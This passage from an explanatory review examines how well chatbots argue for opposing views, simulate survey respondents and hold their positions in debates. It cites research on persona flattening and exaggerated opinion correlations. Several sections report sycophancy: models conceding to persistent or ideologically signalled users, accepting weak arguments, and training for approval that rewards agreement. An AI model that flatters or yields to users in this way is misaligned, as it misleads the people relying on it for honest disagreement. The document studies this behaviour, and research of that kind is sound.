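The models produced varied arguments, but many differed from the ones people had made. A typical model produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments in the human essays, and 40% to 52% of the models' own arguments matched nothing in those essays. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models now produced the argument for better hand washing, and four produced the argument that the obsession with cleanliness began with social changes in the nineteenth century and that advertising keeps it going. Three other arguments each came from only one model: that standards of hygiene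 vary between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, and that control over suburban life is futile because grace comes from accepting its messiness. Some models also made claims that none of the nine writers had made, such as that sterility cuts people off from human connection.

Some people may still hold an unmatched argument, since each debate had only about five human writers. Plenty of readers may believe that sterility is isolating, for example. The small number of writers also makes the missing arguments more worrying, because a view that one invited writer in five expressed could belong to millions of people.

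Kim and colleagues also compared the supporting arguments that human writers and models gave for the same conclusion. They used 16 newspaper debates in which at least three human writers and all five models had shared a main argument. Among the human writers, 41.0% of the supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% for the models in the plain condition and 22.9% in the diversified condition.

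Human writers more often offered a particular case or a specific fix, while models more often offered a general principle with a qualification. A person writing about data breaches recommended "complex passwords" and "frequent software patching", while MiniMax explained that cybersecurity failures create externalities far beyond the company responsible. A person writing about flooding pointed to Hurricane Sandy, while Claude, writing about sex offenders, said that research indicates lower recidivism than for other felons but named no study. A general principle is harder to refute, which makes it less useful to someone who wants to test her own view against it.

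The position-guided condition comes closest to asking a chatbot to play a particular opponent. When all five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique, so the description clearly anchored them. Another comparison had each model write as different people. If a model could work out how a nurse and an economist would each defend the same conclusion, its supporting arguments should vary roughly as much as the arguments those people gave. The models' arguments varied about half as much, with an average unique rate of 18.4% and a best result of 22.2%, even though the researchers had told them each person's main argument, which should have made the task much easier. These rates measure variety, so they do not show how often a model gave the same reasons as its assigned writer.

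The models' essays also had similar structures, tending to open with a thesis, support it briefly and finish with a proposal. In the newspaper debates, 29.4% of the models' supporting paragraphs led straight to a proposal, compared with 12.3% of the human ones, and human writers spent longer developing their support. Asking the models for variety or for a particular person's perspective hardly changed this structure.

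### Arguing for a disfavoured side

A model might also argue badly for a position it would not itself choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each and also in paraphrased form. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The researchers call a model's stable answer its "prior belief", but "stated position" is a safer description.

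Pairs of models then debated each question over three rounds, in turns of up to about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. In the main version the debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides. The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

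1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Overall, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3.

All four models had higher ratings when defending the side that matched their stated position, though the size of the advantage differed. In a second version, where the debaters took turns, it was fairly small for o3 and Gemini. Claude did about as well as o3 when defending its own position, but its overall rating was about 100 points lower (6.0 against 107.6), largely because it did much worse when defending the other side.

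This result may not mean that models argue poorly against their own leaning, because the design cannot separate the quality of the arguing from the appeal of the position. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. The debaters presumably all said no, and the judge presumably would too, so whoever has to defend lying will tend to lose, however well they argue. Letting each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a similar judge is still likely to favour the side that matches the model's own position. The judge behaved as if the position mattered most, choosing the same answer about 85% of the time when it judged the same question repeatedly with different debaters.

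Another result in the study supports this reading. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's stated position and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that defending something one does not believe may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote good cases for unpopular answers and the judge still disagreed with those answers. No human judged these debates, so it is unclear how far either result would hold for human readers.

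In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed short persuasive messages to 4,955 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. The messages argued for or against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. Professional political consultants wrote some of the messages, and GPT-4 wrote the others, either with no persona or using the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. Participants then rated their support for each proposition on a 100-point scale.

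Role-play made little difference. Messages from GPT-4 playing a member of the reader's own party did about one point better than messages from GPT-4 with no persona when they argued for a proposition, and about one point worse when they argued against it. Either difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 did as well as the consultants or better. The version that played the reader's own party beat them on the three positions that the American right tends to favour, by 6.7 points (elections are rigged), 5.9 points (against vaccine mandates) and 4.9 points (for deportation). There was no clear difference on the three opposite positions.

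All eight consultants were Democrats. As Mill would have predicted, they argued less well for views they did not hold than for their own. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as the others, so they had not obviously put in less effort. For a left-leaning user, then, GPT-4 was a better source of persuasive right-wing arguments than a left-wing professional. The researchers had trouble recruiting conservative consultants, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 would have beaten a right-wing professional.

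GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so they would probably do better against the experts. The experiment also measured how persuasive the messages were, rather than how faithfully they represented each side. A message can move Democrats towards deportation with arguments that few supporters of deportation care about, and it may work better for that reason. The one clue about faithfulness is discouraging, since readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time. But this result is hard to interpret, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to avoid obvious party cues and often made it defend positions its character would reject, such as having a Democrat argue that elections are rigged. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced each party to a single typical opinion. Surveys can test more directly how closely such personas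 match real voters.

### Common arguments and missing ones

If the woman who supports assisted dying asks a chatbot for the best case against it, a current model will almost certainly write one, and it will be competent. It will probably include any argument that several opponents would make independently, perhaps that legalisation puts pressure on vulnerable people. Kim and colleagues found that the pooled diversified essays of all five models contained 98.1% of the arguments that more than one human writer had made. The chatbot is a quick and reliable way for her to discover a standard objection she has overlooked.

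Arguments that only one writer had made turned up 67.8% of the time, even with five models each trying to be as varied as possible. The missing ones tended to be narrow proposals, arguments from a specific example, and framings particular to one author. In her case, those might include a hospice doctor's account of a patient who asked to die in March and was glad in June to be alive, or a religious argument that cannot be restated in terms of risks and safeguards. A single plain request is likely to miss most of them. Asking several models for several different cases would help, but she couldn't tell which of the extra arguments real opponents use.

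Better models will not necessarily fix this, because the tools used to score their answers seem to favour common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which are trained on human preferences and used to score answers in post-training. All six favoured essays with a shared argument over essays with a unique one, in roughly 60% to 75% of debates. When a person and a model made the same argument, five of the six favoured the model's essay, almost always by a wide margin. The study did not measure the quality of the arguments, so some of the unusual ones may have been weaker. But if developers train models with scores like these, they are teaching the models to leave out arguments that only a few people would make.

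She can get closer to the missing arguments by describing an opponent in detail, such as a hospice doctor who has changed her mind about the law. That works best if she already knows such a person exists and roughly what they think. But she most needs the chatbot to supply opponents she has never heard of, and she cannot describe them in a prompt.

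## Do simulated people resemble the people they represent?

An opponent of assisted dying also has opinions about taxes, immigration and the police, and these may not be what an outsider would guess. If a supporter of assisted dying asks a chatbot to play an opponent, the character should combine views the way real opponents do. Researchers can test this by giving the same questionnaire to personas and real people.

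In a method called silicon sampling, researchers prompt a model with a profile of each person who answered a survey, including details such as age, gender, race, education and party. The model then answers the survey's questions as that person. After hundreds or thousands of these simulated interviews, the researchers compare the simulated answers with the real ones.

A simulated group can match the real group's total on each question without its members resembling real people. Suppose half of a group supports higher taxes and half supports stricter gun laws. If the two opinions are unrelated, a quarter of the group supports both. If a model gives both opinions to the same simulated people, half of its group supports both, even though each total is correct.

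### Early hopes and early caricatures

The first results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of people who had answered American election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and had it complete a sentence about how each person voted. The correlation between the simulated and real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-3 also wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought 61.2% of its lists were written by people, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had actually written.

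But the profiles included party and ideology, which almost determine how most Americans vote. For independents who leaned towards neither party, the correlations were only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, found that longer answers could also be caricatures, which they defined as simulations that differ recognisably from the model's default answer and exaggerate the persona's distinguishing traits at the expense of the topic. For example, when GPT-4 played a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics, it wrote mostly about identity. It was especially likely to caricature political groups and marginalised groups.

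Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 Americans. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. For several of the 16 identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. According to the researchers, this happens because writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group is often about its members rather than by them. A user who asks a model to play a disabled opponent of assisted dying could therefore get a non-disabled person's idea of what that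 opponent would say.

The models also understated how much people within a group differ. When GPT-4 answered 100 times as the same persona, it typically took only three of five possible positions, while real members of the group varied more. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones have a related fault.

### Opinions that fit together too well

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three model families against three American surveys. The first asked 622 people about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and questioned most of them again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, and the third asked 1,284 people about federal spending. Each persona consisted of a real respondent's age, gender, race, education,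 party and ideology.

Opinions on unrelated issues were roughly 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the personas as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in their answers. All three models took the first survey, with these results:

| Compared with real respondents (1 = the same) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
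| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Comparing one sample of real people with another gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.20, so chance does not explain these figures.

The ratio for unrelated issues affects how much a user learns by asking a simulated Republican about climate policy and then about veterans' care. A real Republican's first answer would only weakly predict the second, but GPT-6.1-Sol's would predict it much better. The user would therefore learn less from each further question and would rarely see the surprising mixtures of opinion that real people have.

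A Democrat who questions a typical simulated Republican would find the two parties more than twice as far apart as they are. Asking for several different Republicans would help little, because opinions within a simulated party varied less than half as much as in the real one, so the new characters would mostly repeat the first.

Variance measures how much answers differ from person to person. If party accounted for 8% of the variance among real people, a ratio of 7.56 would raise its share to about 60%. A user who relied on these personas would conclude that knowing someone's party is almost enough to know what they think.

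Bang and colleagues connect the fault to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are found mostly among people who follow politics closely. A chatbot told to play an ordinary Republican may therefore answer more like a party activist.

The problem was not smaller in larger models, and GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, did worst on every measure. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol took only one of the surveys and answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered each question separately. Seeing its earlier answers may have made GPT-6.1-Sol more consistent. But a chatbot in a real conversation also sees its earlier answers, so GPT-6.1-Sol's results may be the most relevant to a user.

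Other work has found the same exaggeration, including outside the United States. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the simulated variation. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. When two Claude models and a large Llama model simulated responses to the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, nearly every answer depended too heavily on the respondent's country. A model can exaggerate the differences between groups, as these did, and also flatten the differences within them.

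Labels carry some information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But models rely on the label too much. Researchers already use label-based personas in conversation experiments, as in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), where bots stood in for members of the other party.

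### Why most remedies add noise

Developers can try to make the model less predictable by raising its temperature, which makes it more likely to choose less probable words. They can also add a life story to the profile, or tell the model to avoid stereotypes and remember that real people hold mixed views. These changes can all lower the correlations between a persona's opinions, but often for the wrong reason.

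Random answers weaken any correlation. Reliability is the correlation between the answers people give when asked the same question twice. If the errors in two answers are independent,

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of answer 1 × reliability of answer 2)

Suppose a model's personas have an underlying correlation of 0.5 between their views on climate policy and taxes. If the reliability of each answer falls to 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The correlation drops only because the personas answer less consistently, so their opinions about taxes are no more independent than before, though the result may look realistic.

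This is largely what happened with Qwen. With the remedies, its personas were 33% to 59% as reliable as real people. When Bang and colleagues asked these personas the same question twice, the answers fell on opposite sides of the scale 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. Real respondents switched sides 8.1% of the time, even with ten days between the surveys. When the researchers forced the personas to answer more consistently, most of the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

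GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were already at least as stable as people's, so noise was not the problem. Telling it that people hold mixed views did not help much. The correlation between unrelated opinions fell from 4.65 to 4.10 times the human level, but the spread within each party shrank further, from 0.41 to 0.33. Every persona received the same instruction, so they may all have become moderate in the same way.

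A higher temperature did not fix the flattening described earlier either. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until it wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less diverse than people's by most measures.

### Giving each persona its own exceptions

Bang and colleagues' own solution is to give each simulated person stable differences from their party. They call the results latent-predisposition personas, and build them in four steps:

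1. A random draw assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party line on particular issues. Highly engaged personas have no departures, while those with little interest in politics have many.
2. The model reads this description and gives a probability for each possible answer to a survey question.
3. The researchers sharpen the probabilities so that the persona gives much the same answer each time. They raise each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescale the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.
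4. They adjust the answers to match published survey totals, both overall and within each party.

One such persona is a college-educated white man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat but rarely follows politics. He is "noticeably more liberal" than people who share his politics on regulating banks, and "noticeably more conservative" on taxes. These exceptions are invented rather than taken from the real respondent's answers, so the method is meant to produce a realistic population, not a copy of any individual.

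With Qwen on the first survey, unrelated opinions were now 1.10 times as correlated as in people, and reliability was 95% of the human level. The researchers also compared how far each method's whole pattern of correlations differed from the real one, holding reliability at 90% of the human level. The new personas had the smallest error for both Qwen and Gemma on all three surveys. They closed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the gap between the best alternative and a second sample of real people.

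The gains on GPT-6.1-Sol were less consistent. The new personas did much better than the alternatives when the researchers adjusted answers only to the overall totals, but worse than the mixed-views instruction when the adjustment also included party. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each exception to every question on the same subject, so a simulated man described as conservative on taxes gave conservative answers to every tax question.

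A user could apply the first step by telling a chatbot that its character rarely follows politics and breaks with his party on certain issues. But these exceptions did not extend to issues the description left out, so the user would have to name each one, and would then be deciding what the opponent thinks instead of finding out. The later steps require survey results for the population and access to the model's probabilities, neither of which a chat window provides.

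### Personas built from interviews

A persona can instead start from what a real person has said. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read different amounts of this material and predicted each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey.

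Given only demographic details, including political orientation, Claude predicted 60.4% of the answers correctly, barely better than the 59.3% it would have gotten by always choosing the most common answer. Adding an interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their earlier answers, so the best personas came fairly close to the highest accuracy one could realistically expect.

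The demographic personas resembled a generic person more than the individuals they represented. They agreed with the real person 61% of the time, but with a simulation that had no information about that person 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the personas agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

The personas' answers were still more strongly correlated with each other than real people's were. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for demographic personas and 0.21 for personas built from interviews and surveys. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for demographic personas and 0.38 for those built from interviews and surveys. Adding the interviews and surveys therefore removed about 60% of the excess correlation in both cases, but it did not improve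 predictions of how people behaved in games played for real money.

Someone who can interview an opponent for two hours has less need to simulate one, but a shorter interview may be enough to help. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A user might therefore get a more faithful simulation of a hospice doctor by giving the chatbot a long published interview with one. However, the study tested survey answers rather than conversations, and it took place entirely in English in the United States.

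Even these personas would be a poor audience for rehearsing an argument. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with both people and personas, the effects on demographic personas were typically 8.2 times as large as the effects on people. For personas based on interviews and surveys, they were 4.9 times as large. Bang and colleagues also found exaggerated effects when they showed personas news stories that framed an issue in a particular way. The stories moved real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, ordinary Qwen personas' by 0.64 and the new personas' by 0.39 to 0.48. If the woman's best argument wins over a simulated opponent, it would probably have much less effect on a real one.

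### Telling a model which side to take

These surveys describe people with a full profile, but many users will just ask the assistant to play a socialist or a conservative. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such instructions move a model. The study gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of 12 ideological characters and a 70-question political test. The test places answers on scales from 0 to 100, such as economic left to right and progressive to traditional.

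The character explained about 88% of the variance in economic positions and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The researchers had chosen characters from across the political range, so large differences were likely, but the result still shows that each of the seven models would take on very different positions.

The models moved further in some directions than in others. The most extreme economic right-winger ended up an average of 52 points from the model's default position, compared with 38 for the most extreme economic left-winger. The strictest social authoritarian moved 49 points and the most radical social libertarian 26. Six of the seven models started out economically left-wing and socially progressive, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing and authoritarian extremes. The larger moves therefore don't mean that the models played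 right-wingers more readily. On the economic scale, the left-winger finished closer to its extreme, about 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-winger.

Stronger instructions did not always produce stronger views. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when playing a revolutionary leftist than when playing a milder one. The models chose the neutral answer 38% of the time by default, but only 2% of the time as the revolutionary leftist. Real opponents are often undecided about something. The researchers required a single choice for each question, however, which may have hidden some hesitation.

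The characters also rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or right-wing economics with progressive ones. The models tended to return to the usual combinations even when the instructions asked for an unusual one. This could affect the woman's search for opponents. A Catholic trade unionist who wants higher taxes on the rich and opposes assisted dying is a plausible person, but a chatbot may struggle to portray him with both views.

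Smaller and older models adapt less when prompted to take a political side. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling models to take a left-wing or right-wing role had little effect on most of them, even when the prompt included a list of positions on nine issues. Giving them sample questions with answers from one side worked better, which fits the finding that a person's own answers are more useful than a label. In a final test in six languages, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted on both economic and personal questions in every language, while Llama 3.3-70B hardly changed its answers in English.

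Some of the movement was spurious. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in the wrong direction, which suggests that they were responding partly to the form of the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger models move further when given a political persona, and that only they benefit from a detailed description. Larger models can more easily adopt an opponent's general position, but Bang and colleagues' results suggest that they may still fill in the details too neatly.

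### When the model follows the user

A user can change a model's answers without assigning it a role. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift towards the side that a user's words or background suggest. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others included a political assumption or followed a short biography of the user.

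Changing the loaded terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models that anyone can download and 4.2% for the three closed commercial models. The biographies had a clear effect when they stated the user's ideology. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had much less effect.

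This movement was also uneven. Wording and assumptions from one side, generally the liberal one, moved answers 0.74 points from their position on neutral survey questions, while those from the other side moved them 0.23 points. With assigned roles, the larger movements had been towards the right. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that a model's starting position may affect how it responds to a user's signals, but their experiment could not test this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions that came with a biography, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

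Mimicry makes it harder for a user to find disagreement. If the woman asks about "the right to die with dignity", the answer may lean towards her own view. Asking about "assisted suicide", a term that many opponents prefer, might shift it towards theirs. Assigning the chatbot an opponent's role should help more, but these experiments did not test what happens when the role and the user favour opposite views.

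## Can one model keep opposing voices apart and hold its ground?

The woman who supports assisted dying might want several opponents, say a hospice doctor, a disability campaigner and a priest. They are useful only if they stay distinct from one another and keep disagreeing with her, even when she repeats a weak reply. Single essays and questionnaires can't show whether a model manages this, because a character can begin well and fade over the next ten messages.

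### Three ways to stage a panel

She could describe all three characters in one prompt and have the model write everybody's lines, hold a separate conversation with each character, or give each character to a different company's model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the term "multi-persona system" for a chatbot that presents several characters to the user at once. The characters typically run on the same underlying model and may share its memory of the conversation.

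If a single prompt asks for all three characters, the model can make each one differ from those it has already written. Kim and colleagues similarly got more varied essays by asking for several at once. But the characters can also pick up one another's points. Separate conversations prevent that, although all three characters could still make the same argument.

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared personas' separate answers with group discussion, using seven models and 100 questions from real chatbot users. Another model split the answers into individual opinions, and Yao counted how many distinct categories they fell into. When personas answered separately, detailed descriptions produced 46% more categories than no description. When five personas read one another's contributions in a discussion, the gain was only 15%. The gain was largest, at 82%, when each persona answered alone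 and was then asked neutral follow-up questions such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" The comparison is rough because the discussions used fewer personas.

Telling the group to disagree did not spread its opinions further apart. Most of the spread came from naming an occupation, and adding age, race and location sometimes reduced it. So the woman would probably do better to interview the doctor, the campaigner and the priest one at a time than to host a round table. The round table still has some use, because about half of its opinion categories did not appear in the interviews, even after Yao allowed for chance. However, Yao measured how varied the opinions were, not whether anyone holds them.

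Using models from several companies adds some disagreement, but still much less than there is among people. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, had groups of five AI agents answer questionnaires from 12 citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a public question. The average distance between two members' answers was 18.8 for people, about 6.5 for the AI groups and about 9.5 for groups that mixed models from different companies. The agents had no personas, so copies of one model would be expected to give similar answers. It is more telling that models from different companies were only about half as far apart as people.

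Descriptions made a much bigger difference. In a pilot, Flechtner sorted the real members' answers into five clusters and wrote a profile for each. With these profiles the average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, perhaps because each profile described a distinct group while real people often hold similar views. After discussion the agents agreed more about which considerations mattered, but their preferred policies stayed as far apart as before. Flechtner counts the lack of movement on policy as a failure, because people in real assemblies do move closer. It is good news for a user who wants opponents to remain opponents, though the result comes from only 60 discussions of three topics.

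### Drift towards the default view

Early experiments found that simulated opponents gave up their views easily. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had GPT-3.5 and two small open models play them. The characters debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and repeatedly rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The study also included a "default" agent, told only that it was an American, to measure the model's ratings without a partisan role.

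The simulated partisans' ratings moved towards the default agent's, even in debates that didn't include it. Two simulated Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas real partisans tend to grow more extreme in like-minded company. When the researchers retrained one of the models on Republican answers, its characters drifted towards Republican views instead.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found mixed results in debates between agents using Llama 3.2 models, which are now very old. The Republican agent strongly supported an abortion ban and hardened its opposition to gun control, but it joined the others in rejecting a new plant on environmental grounds.

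Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran a similar experiment with Korean personas on six newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each debate, six agents, three on each side of a policy question, talked for three rounds. Each agent privately chose a side before the debate and after every round. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

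Most of this movement was not persuasion, because it did not depend on hearing an opponent. The researchers also ran the agents in isolation, so that each saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups finished in nearly the same place as when the agents heard their opponents.

The agents' instructions had not told them which side they were on. When the researchers added one line restating each agent's position, far fewer agents changed sides with all six models. So a user can prevent much of the drift by stating the character's position and repeating it during the conversation. That may not have been enough for the older models, since Taubenfeld's partisans drifted even though their life stories included their positions.

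The reminder may work only because a model treats it as an order. The doctor would then keep opposing the law, but the woman could not take that firmness as evidence that her arguments had failed.

She would also find it hard to detect drift from the quality of the discussion. Two AI judges rated discussions in which nobody changed sides about as highly as those in which many did. A better warning sign is a character who starts to argue both sides, as most of Jang's agents eventually did. If the hospice doctor makes the case for legalisation without being asked, the model has probably started to revert to its default assistant persona.

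### When the panel confers

A panel may also reach a judgment after discussion that none of its members would have reached alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model first rated the act from 1 to 7 on its own. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed it for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment, and rated it again in private.

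Discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80% when the act harmed someone directly, but made no clear difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many, and an earlier experiment traced this to closer attention to consequences. The models shifted because they gave less weight to moral rules or treated strangers and familiar people more impartially.

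The instruction to agree may explain part of the shift, and the copies were not playing characters. Still, many people oppose assisted dying because they accept a rule against killing. If groups of models tend to give up such rules during discussion, the woman should hear the priest's view before he discusses it with anyone else.

### Why training for approval favours agreement

An opponent who gives in too easily may be showing sycophancy. One likely cause is the way developers use human approval in post-training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r, usually with the formula

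P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and people choose it 55% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring agreement 0.2 points higher, because ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. A chatbot that simply maximises its score will then agree every time, even though people preferred agreement only slightly. Developers usually weaken this effect by limiting how far the training can change the model, and they can also reward honest disagreement.

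People do seem to prefer advice that puts less of the blame on the person asking, according to a *Science* article by Myra Cheng and colleagues cited in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026). *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* also cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs.

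### Giving ground over five turns

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, measured how models respond when a user keeps pressing an argument. In nearly 150,000 conversations, a model playing the user defended a position for five turns against one of four Qwen and Llama models. Other models classified each reply by whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument. The researchers count accepting or amplifying as "adoption", which is a measure of softening because a model can adopt an argument without changing sides.

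When the simulated users argued for the progressive answer to a question, the rate at which models adopted it rose from 40.3% in the first turn to 68.4% in the fifth. When the users argued for the conservative answer, the rate rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. Some of the gap between these rates is due to the models already leaning towards the progressive answer. The rise across turns in both cases is better evidence that models are more likely to adopt an answer when users keep arguing for it.

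The models also gave way to weak arguments nearly as often as to strong ones, which makes them a weak test of a user's argument. By the fifth turn they had adopted 51.2% of the arguments from users with expert knowledge and 41.2% of those from users with little knowledge. Human checkers could usually tell how competent the writer of a message was meant to be, so the difference was visible in the text.

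The user's politics also mattered. When users defended the conservative answer, the models adopted 37.0% of arguments from left-wing users and 10.8% from radical-right users, who gave different reasons for the same conclusion. The models adopted the highest share of arguments, 80.1%, when left-wing users defended a progressive answer. If the woman is on the left, she may be among the users these models are least likely to challenge.

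The models were tougher on arguments that real people had written for Debate.org, a debating website, challenging 62.8% of them at the end and accepting or amplifying only 21.4%. The real debaters had been answering another person, while the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing the model. Elbouanani and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost, and the ones they tested are well behind the best current systems. The models were also responding as themselves, not playing an opponent.

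A single concession may lead to others. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument appeared as their own earlier statement, far more than when it came from a fellow participant. If the hospice doctor has already written that safeguards address her worry, that sentence stays in the conversation and could make her later replies more likely to concede too. Starting a new conversation may then work better than trying to persuade her to return to her role.

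### Quarrels in which the other person is absent

Many people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner, a relative or a friend. The chatbot gets only the user's account, so if it takes the user's side, nobody is there to argue for the other person.

ELEPHANT, a test by Myra Cheng's team, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes posts where the top-ranked reply said the poster was in the wrong. The test checks a model's answers for signs of flattery, including emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the poster's framing.

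Isley and colleagues doubted that the top-ranked reply should be the standard. Even where both that reply and a model had blamed the poster, participants in their experiment disagreed 27% of the time. They therefore compared each model with itself. The model judged the same situation twice, once as the poster told it and once in a neutral third-person version. Its deference score is

share of cases judged more leniently in the first person + ½ × share judged the same

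A score of 0.5 means that the user gains nothing on average by being a party to the quarrel. Isley and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so these models did not favour the poster. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. It would get that score if, for example, it judged 16% of cases more leniently in the first person, 4% more harshly and the other 80% the same way.

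This is a good result for the three commercial models, but it is limited because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the score and nobody argued with the verdict. The neutral version also came from the poster's account, so anything the poster left out was missing from both versions. A model can treat a one-sided story even-handedly and still reach a conclusion that the absent sister would find outrageous. This independence also doesn't seem to extend to politics, where Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's stated ideology changed the answers of similar models.

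### Stubbornness and open-mindedness

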